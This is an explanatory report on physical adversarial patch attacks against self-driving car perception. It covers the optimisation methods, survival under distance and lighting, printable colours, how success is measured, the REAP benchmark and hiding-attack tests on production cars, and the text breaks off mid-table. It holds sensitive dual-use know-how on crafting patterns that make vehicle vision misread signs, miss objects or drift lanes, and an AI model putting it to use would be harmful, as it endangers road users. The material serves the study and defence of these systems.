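# Physical patch attacks on self-driving cars: which perception tasks are most exposed, and why

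## How a driving system sees, and what a patch attack is

A physical patch attack is an attempt to mislead a computer vision system by placing a specially computed pattern in front of its camera. The pattern may be a sticker on a road sign, a poster on the back of a van or a painted area on the road surface. People tend to take it for graffiti or decoration, but it can cause the neural network that processes the camera image to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, miss a parked car or detect a bend in a straight lane. Cars are an obvious target because their cameras film public roads, where anyone can leave a pattern, and their software acts on the images at once, usually without a person checking what it has recognised.

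That software does several tasks on the same image. Researchers have built patches against at least four of them: recognising traffic signs, detecting vehicles and people, estimating distance, and finding the lane.

### From camera frame to steering command

A modular driving system splits driving into stages, each of which passes its result to the next. For example, in *Architecture 1.0* of Autoware, an open-source driving software project, sensor data feed perception, perception feeds planning, planning feeds control, and control operates the vehicle. This is still the project's default design, although Autoware's *Architecture design* now includes AI planning alongside it. Some newer planners go from images to a path without separate tasks.

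Suppose a car is following a van. The camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A detection network finds the van in that frame. Tracking software then matches it with the van in earlier frames, gives it an identity number and estimates its velocity. A prediction module extrapolates where it will go. The planner receives the van as an entry in a list of objects. In Autoware, each entry contains a class, a shape and predicted paths. The planner uses the list to choose a trajectory, and the controller turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

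Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), point out that an error in perception can therefore lead to a faulty plan and then to sudden braking or a collision. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, adds that these systems offer little human oversight along the way. Yet later stages can also compensate for an error. If a detector in Autoware briefly loses an object, the software can use tracking data to retain it, so a patch that hides the van in one frame may not affect the driving. Another *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the whole vehicle.

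The four tasks produce different kinds of output. A sign classifier takes a small image, usually a crop around the sign, and assigns a probability to each sign type it was trained to recognize. The most probable type becomes the label.

An object detector locates and classifies objects. Khan and colleagues write its output as a set of triples, each with a bounding box, a class and a confidence score. The detector generates many more candidates than it reports. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes each candidate as a box confidence, which expresses whether there is an object, and a probability for every class. The detector reports a candidate only when these values pass thresholds.

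Depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel (a depth map) or for every detected object. A single image isn't enough to determine distance uniquely, because a small car nearby and a large one further away can fill the same pixels. Networks that estimate depth from one image therefore rely on regularities learned in training. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) says these include object boundaries, shading, silhouettes and the way objects meet the ground. A stereo system uses two cameras and works out distance from the offset between a point's positions in the two images.

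In lane detection, the network marks where the lane lines run, and the software describes each line as a row of points or a fitted curve. The car uses these to calculate the centre of its lane.

Errors in depth estimation and lane detection vary in size, whereas a label is either right or wrong and a detector either reports a pedestrian or does not. A distance can be wrong by half a metre or by thirty, and a lane curve can drift slightly or leave the road. Researchers therefore have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack on depth or lanes, which makes percentages from different tasks hard to compare.

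### What counts as a patch

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted area whose pattern someone has optimised to make a neural network give a wrong output. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, express the difference from older attacks in two short formulas. The older attacks add faint noise δ to the whole image x, giving x′ = x + δ. A patch attack uses a mask m, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else:

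x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged. Faint noise can be invisible to people, but the attacker must be able to alter every pixel after the camera has recorded it, which on a car means breaking into the data stream. A patch is visible but requires no access to the car. It can also affect the network's output beyond its own edges, because each output value depends on a wider area of the image, called the receptive field.

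Adversarial camouflage is an optimised pattern that covers much or all of an object, usually a vehicle, so that it works from many angles. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, treat camouflage, which covers a vehicle's full surface, as a separate threat from a decal, which is flat, bounded and removable, and fits on adhesive vinyl.

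Two related kinds of physical attack work differently. One uses a projector or laser to cast a false image or disturb the camera, so the attacker's equipment has to be running as the car passes. The other alters the camera rather than the objects in view. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera, and He and colleagues studied small scratches on the lens or its cover. This tampering affects one vehicle and requires time alone with it, whereas a patch in the scene affects any vulnerable car that drives past until someone removes it.

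The methods behind patches date from 2017 and 2018. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make a pattern that keeps working when the viewpoint changes. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch itself, with a sticker that made a network label a photograph of a banana as a toaster. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) applied the idea to driving by putting stickers on a stop sign.

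### The objective

Nearly all of these patterns come out of the same kind of optimisation problem. In general form it reads:

max over p of Eₜ[ L( f( A(x, p, t) ), y ) ]

In the formula, x is an image of the scene without the patch, p is the pattern, and t is one set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light level. The operator A pastes the pattern into the scene as it would look under those conditions. The network f processes the resulting image, and y is the correct output. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from y. Eₜ is the expected value, in practice an average over many randomly drawn conditions, and "max over p" means a search for the pattern that makes this average as large as possible.

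Engineers train a network by adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pattern to increase the loss. Both usually rely on gradients, which indicate how a small change in each adjustable value would change the loss. Athalye and colleagues sample new viewing conditions at every step of the search to keep it from producing a pattern that works only from a single position.

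Brown and colleagues also average over many images x, so that their patch works against any background. Their attack is *targeted*, meaning it raises the probability of one particular wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the network makes any error.

The same formula applies to each task, with different f, y and L. For a sign classifier, the loss may grow as the probability of the correct sign falls. For a depth network, it can measure the gap between estimated and true distance, and for a lane detector, how far the predicted lane curve shifts sideways. The operator A also changes, because a sticker on a sign faces the approaching car almost directly, while a pattern on the road appears at a shallow angle, looking shorter than it is and widening as the car gets closer.

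### Why the pattern must survive distance, angle and light

A pattern computed for one fixed image depends on the exact pixel values in that image. If the camera moves slightly or the sun comes out, those values change and the effect often disappears. The remedy is the average Eₜ in the formula, which Athalye and colleagues named *expectation over transformation*. In simulation, they optimised 1,000 flat images this way and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scale, rotation, position, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. In the same test, it labelled a baseball as an espresso, the attacker's chosen label, in 59 of 100 photographs.

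The average matters even more when the car is moving. Zhao and colleagues explain that a patterned stop sign's apparent size and shape, and the light it reflects, all change as the car approaches, while the pattern stays fixed. The attack has to work early and in more than a few frames. They cite a braking distance of about 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road, so a pattern that takes effect only at five metres is too late, because the car has already begun to brake.

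The attacker has to decide which conditions to include. *Vision Transformers* (2025) gives a typical set of ranges: rotation of up to 20 degrees either way, scaling from 25% to 125% of the original size, moderate changes in brightness and contrast, and some distortion and noise. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger change to the object. Simulated changes may also miss real physical effects, so Eykholt and colleagues optimised over photographs of actual signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, as well as over synthetic variations.

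Distance also limits a patch attack, because a far-off patch covers few pixels and its fine detail blurs together. Shrestha and colleagues calculated this effect for decals seen from the air. With a pattern 256 elements wide on a two-metre decal, and each image pixel covering 5.6 centimetres of the scene, about seven elements across fall into a single pixel, so only the coarser structure can reach the network. The same geometry applies to a sign or van seen from far down the road.

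### Why the colours must be printable

A computer can specify colours that no printer can print. To account for this, attackers often add a penalty called the *non-printability score* to the optimisation. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives the score as the squared distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour, summed over all pixels in the patch. A low score means that the printed patch should look much like the computed one.

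The list of printable colours is often generic, but Shrestha and colleagues measured theirs by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. In repeated simulations, restricting patches to the measured colours did not consistently weaken the attack. The restriction raised the attack's success on three of six networks that label every pixel of an image from a fixed set of classes, and lowered it on two of four object detectors, where patches had very little effect with or without the restriction. Real decals printed and fixed to die-cast model vehicles produced no successes, but the test was too small to rule out the success rate of about 12% that the simulation had predicted.

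Both printing and photographing a patch can change its colours. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a patch printed on ordinary paper looked less saturated in a photograph than on screen, and that its quality depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. Digital copies of the patches did not reproduce what the researchers had observed with the printed ones. Tests that paste a patch into stored images are therefore weaker evidence of how an attack would work on the road than tests that film a printed patch.

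### What the attacker wants and knows

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two goals. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss something that is there. Against a detector, it pushes either the box confidence or the object's class probability below the reporting threshold. An *appearing attack* makes the system report something that is not there, such as a stop sign where there is only a poster. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, hiding attacks typically lead towards a collision and appearing attacks towards needless braking. Attacks on depth estimation and lane detection fit these categories less neatly, because they often leave the object or lane line in the output but move it to the wrong place.

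The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. A *white-box attack* assumes the attacker knows the target network fully, including its structure and weights, and so can compute its gradients directly. A *transfer attack* uses a pattern designed on one network against another whose workings the attacker does not know. Carmakers do not normally publish their networks, but Eykholt and colleagues defend the white-box assumption because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a close approximation of the network by reverse engineering, and because anyone designing a defence should know what the strongest attacker could do.

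Transfer is possible but less dependable. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four image classifiers at once, and it also fooled a fifth that they had not used in the design. To work reliably on any image and in any position, the patch had to be much larger than one made for a single known image. They also tried a printed patch on another company's phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not optimised the patch for printing, which may partly explain the weak result. A sticker on a road sign fills that much of the frame only when the car is very close, if ever.

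## What it means for a task to be exposed

A road sign covers only a tiny part of the camera image for most of a car's approach, whereas the back of a van can fill a much larger part for as long as the car follows it. An attacker can therefore alter more of the image with a patch on the van than with one on the sign, whatever networks the car uses.

A task's exposure to attack has three parts. *Opportunity* covers the attacker's access to a suitable surface, how large that surface looks to the camera and how long it stays in view. *Output error* is the difference between the task's output and the correct output, such as a missed sign or a distance estimate six metres too long. *Driving effect* is the resulting change in the car's behaviour, such as a collision, a needless stop or a drift out of the lane.

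A patch can cause large errors in a perception task's output without changing how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector, using footage of printed stop signs on a real road. The detectors missed the sign in 5% to 71% of frames on average, depending on the combination, with high miss rates in several. When the researchers fed these detection rates into a driving simulator at 25 to 35 mph, the car still stopped at the line in every run, because its tracking software had registered the sign before the car needed to brake. The attacks affected driving only after the same researchers redesigned the patterns with braking distance in mind.

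Lane detection shows nearly the reverse. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied automated lane centering, a driver-assistance function that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The attack is hard to stage because it requires laying a very large patch on a public road. A single misread frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph, because the steering can turn only so fast. But the error recurs in frame after frame, and in the paper's simulations the car left its lane in less than a second on average. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites these two results as a reason for testing in a closed loop, where the car's reaction changes what its camera sees next.

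### Who can reach the surface

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveys 53 papers and finds attack patterns on stop signs, road surfaces, vehicles, clothes and billboards. Some of these surfaces are much easier to reach than others. A pedestrian can reach many road signs, although tampering with them is illegal and other people may notice. To cover part of a lane, an attacker has to work in the middle of the road. Sato and colleagues, whose patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, consider this very difficult unless the work looks like ordinary road repair.

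Attackers who use their own property avoid most of these problems. The owner of a van can decorate it at home and choose which car to drive in front of. Clothing is even more mobile. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) simulates pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, who can choose where and when to stand. A billboard stays in one place, but whoever rents it can legally put a picture there.

The attacker's goal also determines which surfaces are useful. Hiding a particular stop sign requires altering that sign or putting something in front of it, while an attacker who wants a false one to appear may be able to use any surface in the camera's view, including a poster or the back of a van. A pattern on the van can also serve attacks on other tasks, by making a detector miss the vehicle or a depth network misjudge its distance. Attackers have fewer options against lane detection, since they have mostly used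 the road itself.

### How large it looks, and for how long

The size of an upright object in the image follows from the geometry of a simple pinhole camera, which Wang, Luo and colleagues also use:

s = f × L / D

Here L is the object's real size, D is its distance and s is its size in pixels. The focal length f, also in pixels, measures how strongly the camera magnifies. If a camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels and points straight ahead from 1.3 metres above a flat road, a sign 0.75 metres across spans about 22 pixels at 50 metres and 75 pixels at 15 metres. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, the car covers the 35 metres between those points in 2.6 seconds. At 20 frames per second, the camera records about 52 frames in that time.

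When a car approaches a sign at constant speed, most camera frames show the sign small, because its image grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. Suppose the sign grows from 22 to 225 pixels as the car goes from 50 metres away to 5. It reaches the midpoint, about 124 pixels, only at 9 metres, so just 9% of the frames show it larger than that. Wang, Luo and colleagues derived the rule that the number of frames at pixel size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attackers sampled sizes evenly from a range when they averaged over viewing conditions, which gave large, close signs far more weight than they have on a real drive.

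A pattern on the road shrinks much faster with distance than an upright sign does. A point on a flat road at distance D appears f × h / D pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and h is its height above the road. That is 195 pixels at 10 metres and 130 at 15 metres, so the five metres of road between them take up 65 pixels of image height. The five metres between 40 and 45 metres take up only about 5 pixels. The image height of a short stretch of road is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance, while that of an upright sign is inversely proportional to the distance itself.

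This helps explain why road patches need to be so long. Sato and colleagues began their tests with the near edge of the patch seven metres ahead of the car. With the example camera, a 36-metre patch in that position would be about 233 pixels high, and its nearest five metres would take up half of that height. At 45 mph, the car would reach the far end in 2.1 seconds. The patch covers many more pixels in width, however. At 10 metres, 5.4 metres of road span 810 pixels, so the part of the pattern close to the car can dominate the area of the image where a lane detector looks for lines.

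A panel on the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane, can stay about the same size in the image because its distance from the car can stay almost constant. A panel one metre across on a van 20 metres ahead spans 75 pixels, the same as the sign at 15 metres. The sign exceeds that size for about 0.8 seconds before the car is within four metres of it, while the panel keeps its size for as long as the car follows the van at that distance. At 20 frames per second, one minute of following gives the attacker 1,200 frames.

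| Surface | Distance from camera | Size in the image | Time at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign, 0.75 m across | 50 m | 22 pixels | start of approach |
| The same sign | 15 m | 75 pixels | 2.6 seconds later |
| Five metres of road | 40–45 m | 5 pixels high | start of approach |
| The same stretch of road | 10–15 m | 65 pixels high | 2.2 seconds later |
| Panel on lead vehicle, 1 m across | 20 m | 75 pixels | as long as the car follows |

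These numbers are for one assumed camera. Doubling the focal length would double every size and narrow the field of view. Many networks also shrink the camera image before processing it, so they get fewer pixels than the table gives.

A task's exposure also depends on how much of the image the object fills. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that researchers usually optimise patches against pedestrian detection on photographs about 600 pixels wide. Driving datasets contain images 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide, in which pedestrians fill a smaller share of the frame, and existing patches work less well on them. Strong results on close-range photographs of people therefore overstate how well a patch would work on a road.

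### Why the errors have no common scale

Once the pattern is in view, researchers measure its effect differently for each task. For signs, they usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of frames or drives in which the attack worked. This rate depends on which frames they include and on how well the network performs without an attack.

The 71% success rate in the stop sign tests, for example, mostly reflects the detector's short range rather than the attack. It is an average over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and the detector was an older network called YOLO v2. Beyond 20 metres, the network failed to detect even an unaltered sign, yet those five bands count as successes of practically 100%. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the patterned sign slightly more often than the clean one. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, where the success rate was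 10% from 5 to 10 metres and 42% from 4 to 5.

For vehicles and people, the usual measure is *mean average precision*, which combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box normally counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A patch can therefore lower the score without hiding anyone. Cao and colleagues show images in which the detector splits a pedestrian into several small boxes or draws one box around the upper body alone. Precision drops to nearly zero, although the detector doesn't miss anyone completely.

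They propose a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if at least one person in the image has no box touching them at all. Results for the same patch vary widely with the measure used. In one test, they tried a patch that an earlier method had optimised on YOLO v2 against the newer YOLO v3. Precision fell to 32%, and 52% of the people no longer had a valid box. By the stricter count, the attack succeeded in 36% of images. The 52% is a share of people and the 36% is a share of images, and a crowded image offers more chances for someone to go undetected. The stricter count also assumes that a box around any part of a person will make the car brake, which depends on the software that receives the box.

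Depth errors are measured in metres. He and colleagues summarize earlier attacks on depth estimation from a single camera, listing mean errors above 6 metres for printed patches on a vehicle and above 10 metres for textures that cover it. Six metres is 30% of the distance to a van 20 metres ahead but only 7.5% at 80 metres, where the car has more time to correct its estimate. The average size of the error also omits its direction, which matters because the car may brake late if the van seems too far away, or brake unnecessarily if it seems too close.

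Lane errors can also be measured in metres, but researchers often score lane detection by *accuracy*, the share of points on the detected line that lie within a set distance, usually 20 pixels, of the true line in the image. With the example camera, 20 pixels is 13 centimetres on the road at 10 metres away and 60 centimetres at 45 metres, so the same score can represent very different errors. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) adds that accuracy gives distant points as much weight as near ones, although near ones matter more for steering.

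They attacked four lane-detection networks in 100 one-second driving scenes and simulated how far the car would drift from the centre of its lane with each one. SCNN had the highest accuracy under attack, 68%, and the car drifted 0.48 metres on average. PolyLaneNet scored 59% but had the smallest drift, 0.38 metres, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favoured the less robust network. Within each network, too, accuracy under attack was at best weakly related to drift.

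Testing several tasks in one study does not make their results comparable. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests detection and depth estimation on the same driving dataset, but scores detection by precision and depth estimation by the average size of the depth error. There is no common scale for comparing ten points of lost precision with two metres of depth error. The paper also doesn't compare attack strengths across types of attack, because each type has its own parameters, such as the amount of blur or the focal length.

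The success rate of an attack on depth estimation or lane detection also depends on the threshold the researchers choose. Sato and colleagues counted an attack on lane centering as successful if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road, the distances at which a typical car in a typical US lane begins to cross the line. The car had to move that far within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. A drift of 0.4 metres in that time therefore counts as a success on a local road but not on a highway, even if the network made the same error.

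Effect on driving seems a natural scale for comparing tasks, since every task can contribute to a collision, but Shen and colleagues warn that whole-vehicle results are comparable only if they use the same driving scenario and calculate the metric the same way. Only about a quarter of the works they surveyed tested the effect on a vehicle's driving, and for camera-based object detection, the most studied task, the share was 7.4%. For most attacks published by then, output error was the only part of exposure that anyone had measured.

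### From single frames to a whole approach

Even a reliable success rate per frame is not enough to work out how often an attack succeeds over a whole approach, because that also depends on how the car combines frames. Some production cars, for example, remember a sign once they have detected it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

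Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, turned these two conditions into formulas. Let p₁ to pₙ be the success rates at n separate moments. In simplified form, the chance of success over the approach is:

hiding (all moments): p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

appearing (any moment): 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If an approach has ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment works at all ten in about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment works at least once in about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To succeed in 90% of approaches, the hiding attack would need to work about 99% of the time at each moment, and the appearing attack about 21%.

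A moment here is the shortest stretch of driving in which the software can register a sign, so n depends on the car. In the example with the 0.75-metre sign, the 2.6-second approach contains about ten moments if the software needs a quarter of a second, but only two or three if it needs a full second. Wang, Xie and colleagues assume that a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds. If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five moments, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%.

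They also proved that an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack with the same success rate per moment. A hiding attack must succeed at every moment, which includes the single success an appearing attack needs. Some hiding attacks may still be easier than some appearing attacks, because their rates per moment may be very different.

An average success rate doesn't show when during the approach an attack works. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50%, but it never succeeds as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack. The YOLO v2 pattern discussed above averages 57% over the last 30 metres, but Wang, Xie and colleagues got 6.6% when they applied the all-moments rule to it, using a range of speeds and registration times.

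Both formulas assume that success at one moment does not change the odds at the next. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene in the same light, so an attack tends to succeed or fail on them together. If all ten moments always shared one outcome, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and the appearing attack in 10% instead of 65%. Real approaches probably lie between these extremes, so the formulas tend to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing ones. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues on production cars, each pattern worked either in all three runs or in none. This fits strongly linked outcomes, but three runs are too few to confirm them.

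Under the all-moments rule, however, a hiding attack's chance of success is never higher than its lowest success rate at any single moment. An appearing attack's chance of success is never lower than its highest rate at any single moment. Both limits hold whether or not the moments are independent, so the worst and best moments of an approach are more informative than the average.

Some functions follow neither of these rules. Tracking software falls between them, because it can keep track of an object through short gaps and may require several detections before it registers a new one. In lane centering, errors build up. A camera running at 20 frames per second records 50 frames in the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow, and 50 separate shifts of 0.3 millimetres would add up to only 15 millimetres. The car can drift much further because the steering angle increases from frame to frame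 and the car turns away from its original direction. A lane attack therefore has to keep pushing the car the same way for long enough, but no single error has to be large.

### Questions for each task

These differences lead to a set of questions that apply equally to sign recognition, object detection, depth estimation and lane detection:

- Which surfaces can carry a pattern against this task, and who can reach them?
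- How many pixels does the pattern cover at the distance where the car has to react, and for how many seconds?
- What did the researchers measure, and how well did the network perform without the pattern?
- Did they know the target network, and did they film a printed pattern or paste a digital one into stored images?
- Does the error have to occur at every moment or only once, or does it build up over time?
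- Has anyone tested how a whole car reacts, and in which driving scenario?

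## Traffic signs: classifying and recognising them

To obey a traffic sign, a car's software must find it in the camera image and identify it. A sign classifier does only the second job, usually on an image already cropped to the sign. Production cars must search whole frames while driving, and most attempts to hide a sign from them have failed, even with patterns that worked well in earlier tests.

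### Why a cropped sign is easier to attack

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to make one wrong sign type more probable than the right one. This is easier because the classifier receives a cropped image that contains little besides the sign. A detector processes the whole frame, in which the same sign may fill only a few hundred pixels. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked YOLO v5, a detector that produces 25,200 candidate boxes for an image 640 pixels square.

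Several of those boxes overlap the sign, and the detector reports the sign if even one of them scores above the reporting threshold. A hiding attack therefore has to push all of their scores below it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) describes a widespread belief that this makes detectors much harder to fool than classifiers. In this view, the thousands of candidate boxes act like an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined.

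The first well-known attack on road signs was Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), by Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier give their chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a second version in which the attacker covers the whole sign with a printed poster and can change any part of its surface. But *Adversarial camera stickers* cites work from 2017 in which the RP2 signs failed to fool the best detectors of the time. The 2019 review concluded that such signs were not yet dangerous to detectors, which autonomous vehicles use more often than classifiers.

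Researchers still test new attacks on cropped images of signs. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a ring-shaped patch that follows the edge of a sign and leaves its number or symbol uncovered, so that drivers are less likely to notice the patch. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests on 128×128-pixel images, its best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

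For the physical test, they printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photos. The patches fooled the network they were designed on in 78.3% of cases and three other networks in 43% to 52%. A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 0.75-metre road sign does from 5.4 metres, so the test covers only the very end of a normal approach. Even within this range, the success rate fell as the camera moved back.

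### Attacks on sign detectors

Detectors soon proved vulnerable too. In 2018 the RP2 researchers adapted their method to hide signs from detectors and reported a success rate of 63.5%, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues reported 60.5% for a hiding attack presented in 2019. They also developed a nested pattern for appearing attacks, with a small design at the centre that works at close range and a larger one around it that works from further away.

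Jia and colleagues trained YOLO v5 on road signs and then attacked it in four ways. They made a 40 km/h sign disappear, made the detector read it as any other sign, made it read the sign as 60 km/h, and made it report a 5 km/h sign where there was only a meaningless pattern. To prepare the patterns for a moving camera, they added blur and low resolution to the simulated viewing conditions. They then filmed the printed signs from a vehicle driving towards them at 20 to 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away. The results, as shares of frames, were:

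- 96% for hiding the sign
- 90% for any wrong reading
- 93% for a reading of 60 km/h
- 60% for the false 5 km/h sign

The hiding pattern also transferred well, succeeding 71% to 98% of the time on four detectors that Jia and colleagues had not used to design it. The pattern that turned 40 into 60 reached 59% on one of these detectors and failed completely on another. At distances of 25 to 30 metres, it worked in only 3% of frames when the sign was mounted 1.5 metres high, but in 57% when the sign was raised to 5.5 metres.

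An attack's success on one sign is a poor predictor of its success on another. Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the hiding attack of Jia and colleagues and nearly matched its published success rate under the original conditions (98.7% against 98.8%). When they used the same method on a stop sign outdoors, it worked in 47.5% of frames. Between 15 and 20 metres it worked in only 3.1%, which gives a car a good chance to read the sign halfway through the approach.

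They also compared the hiding and appearing attacks of Zhao and colleagues. In single frames, hiding worked about three times as often as appearing against the network each pattern was designed on. But over a car's whole approach, they calculated a success rate of 45% for hiding and 88% for appearing, because a car that remembers signs has to see a false one only once. On other networks, the rates over a whole approach were 12% for hiding and 64% for appearing. The nested pattern matters much less by this measure. Adding it to an RP2 appearing attack raised the average success rate in single frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised the rate over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

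An attacker who knows enough about the network may find a detector almost as easy to fool as a classifier. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed patches that stay harmless until a trigger appears, such as coloured light on the sign or a traffic cone beside it. On digital images with coloured light as the trigger, success rates for each attack goal ranged from 80% to 100% on five sign classifiers and from 75% to 96% on three detectors. Physical conditions made a larger difference than the type of model. With a cone as the trigger and the camera five metres from a stop sign, the success rate on YOLO v5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the researchers moved the cone away from the sign.

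### Testing patches on thousands of real signs

Most physical tests use only a few printed signs, and most digital tests don't account for the angle and lighting of the sign they alter. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark designed to avoid both problems. It contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, the software works out the viewing angle, brightness and contrast, then uses them to draw a digital patch onto the sign as it would look in that photograph. The researchers checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

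They then attacked three detectors they had trained on road signs. The attacker had full knowledge of the network but had to use one patch for all signs of the same type, since a real attacker would probably want a sticker that works on any stop sign. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or mislabelled it. The table shows how often each detector made either error.

| Detector | No patch | One patch, 10 × 10 inches | Two patches, 10 × 20 inches each |
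|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% |

The small patch, about 25 centimetres square, added only 11 to 18 percentage points to the error rate. It would cover about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign, and the two large patches together would cover 37%. Hingun and colleagues point out that the early attacks on stop signs used patches close to the larger size, which helps explain their high success rates. Patches that large are easy to see.

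The benchmark also shows that simpler tests exaggerate how well the attack works. Hingun and colleagues repeated the attack using a common older method, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds and rotates it slightly. They compared the results with those from a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The small patch fooled YOLOF on 89% of the drawn signs that it had detected without a patch, but on 39% of the real ones. For Faster R-CNN, the rates were 73% and 39%. Results on the drawings also did not predict which types of sign would be easiest to attack.

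Lighting accounts for a good part of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, the patch kept its original colours and brightness, and the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Correcting the viewing angle had a smaller effect. A patch on a shaded sign is darker and has less contrast than the same patch on a screen, and many digital tests don't account for this.

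Training on patched images protected some networks well. Faster R-CNN then made errors on only 3.1% of signs without a patch and 3.8% of signs with the small patch, but YOLOF still failed on 58% of signs with the two large patches. DINO made fewer errors with the small patch than without it, and Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the training patches. They call for more research before anyone relies on this defence.

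REAP tests only single frames and adds its patches digitally. But it includes many small, distant and partly hidden signs, so it is a better guide to ordinary traffic than a few photographs of one sign.

### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the broadest test of hiding attacks on production cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They call the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which is which or which model they left out, partly because of an agreement with the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

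The researchers tested versions of three attacks that hide signs from detectors: RP2 for detectors and the methods of Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. For each attack, they designed one pattern on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN, both for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed limit sign. All were transfer attacks, since the cars' own networks are secret. There were six patterns for each of the five pairings of car and sign, giving 30 combinations.

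The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They made three runs for each combination. They could not see what the cars detected in each frame, so they judged the results from the dashboard display. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the sign did not appear on the display before the car passed it. Speed limits appear only as the car passes the sign, so the researchers checked for them at that point. Without a pattern, every car displayed its signs in every run.

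| Car and sign | Remembered a sign 60 seconds after it was hidden | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
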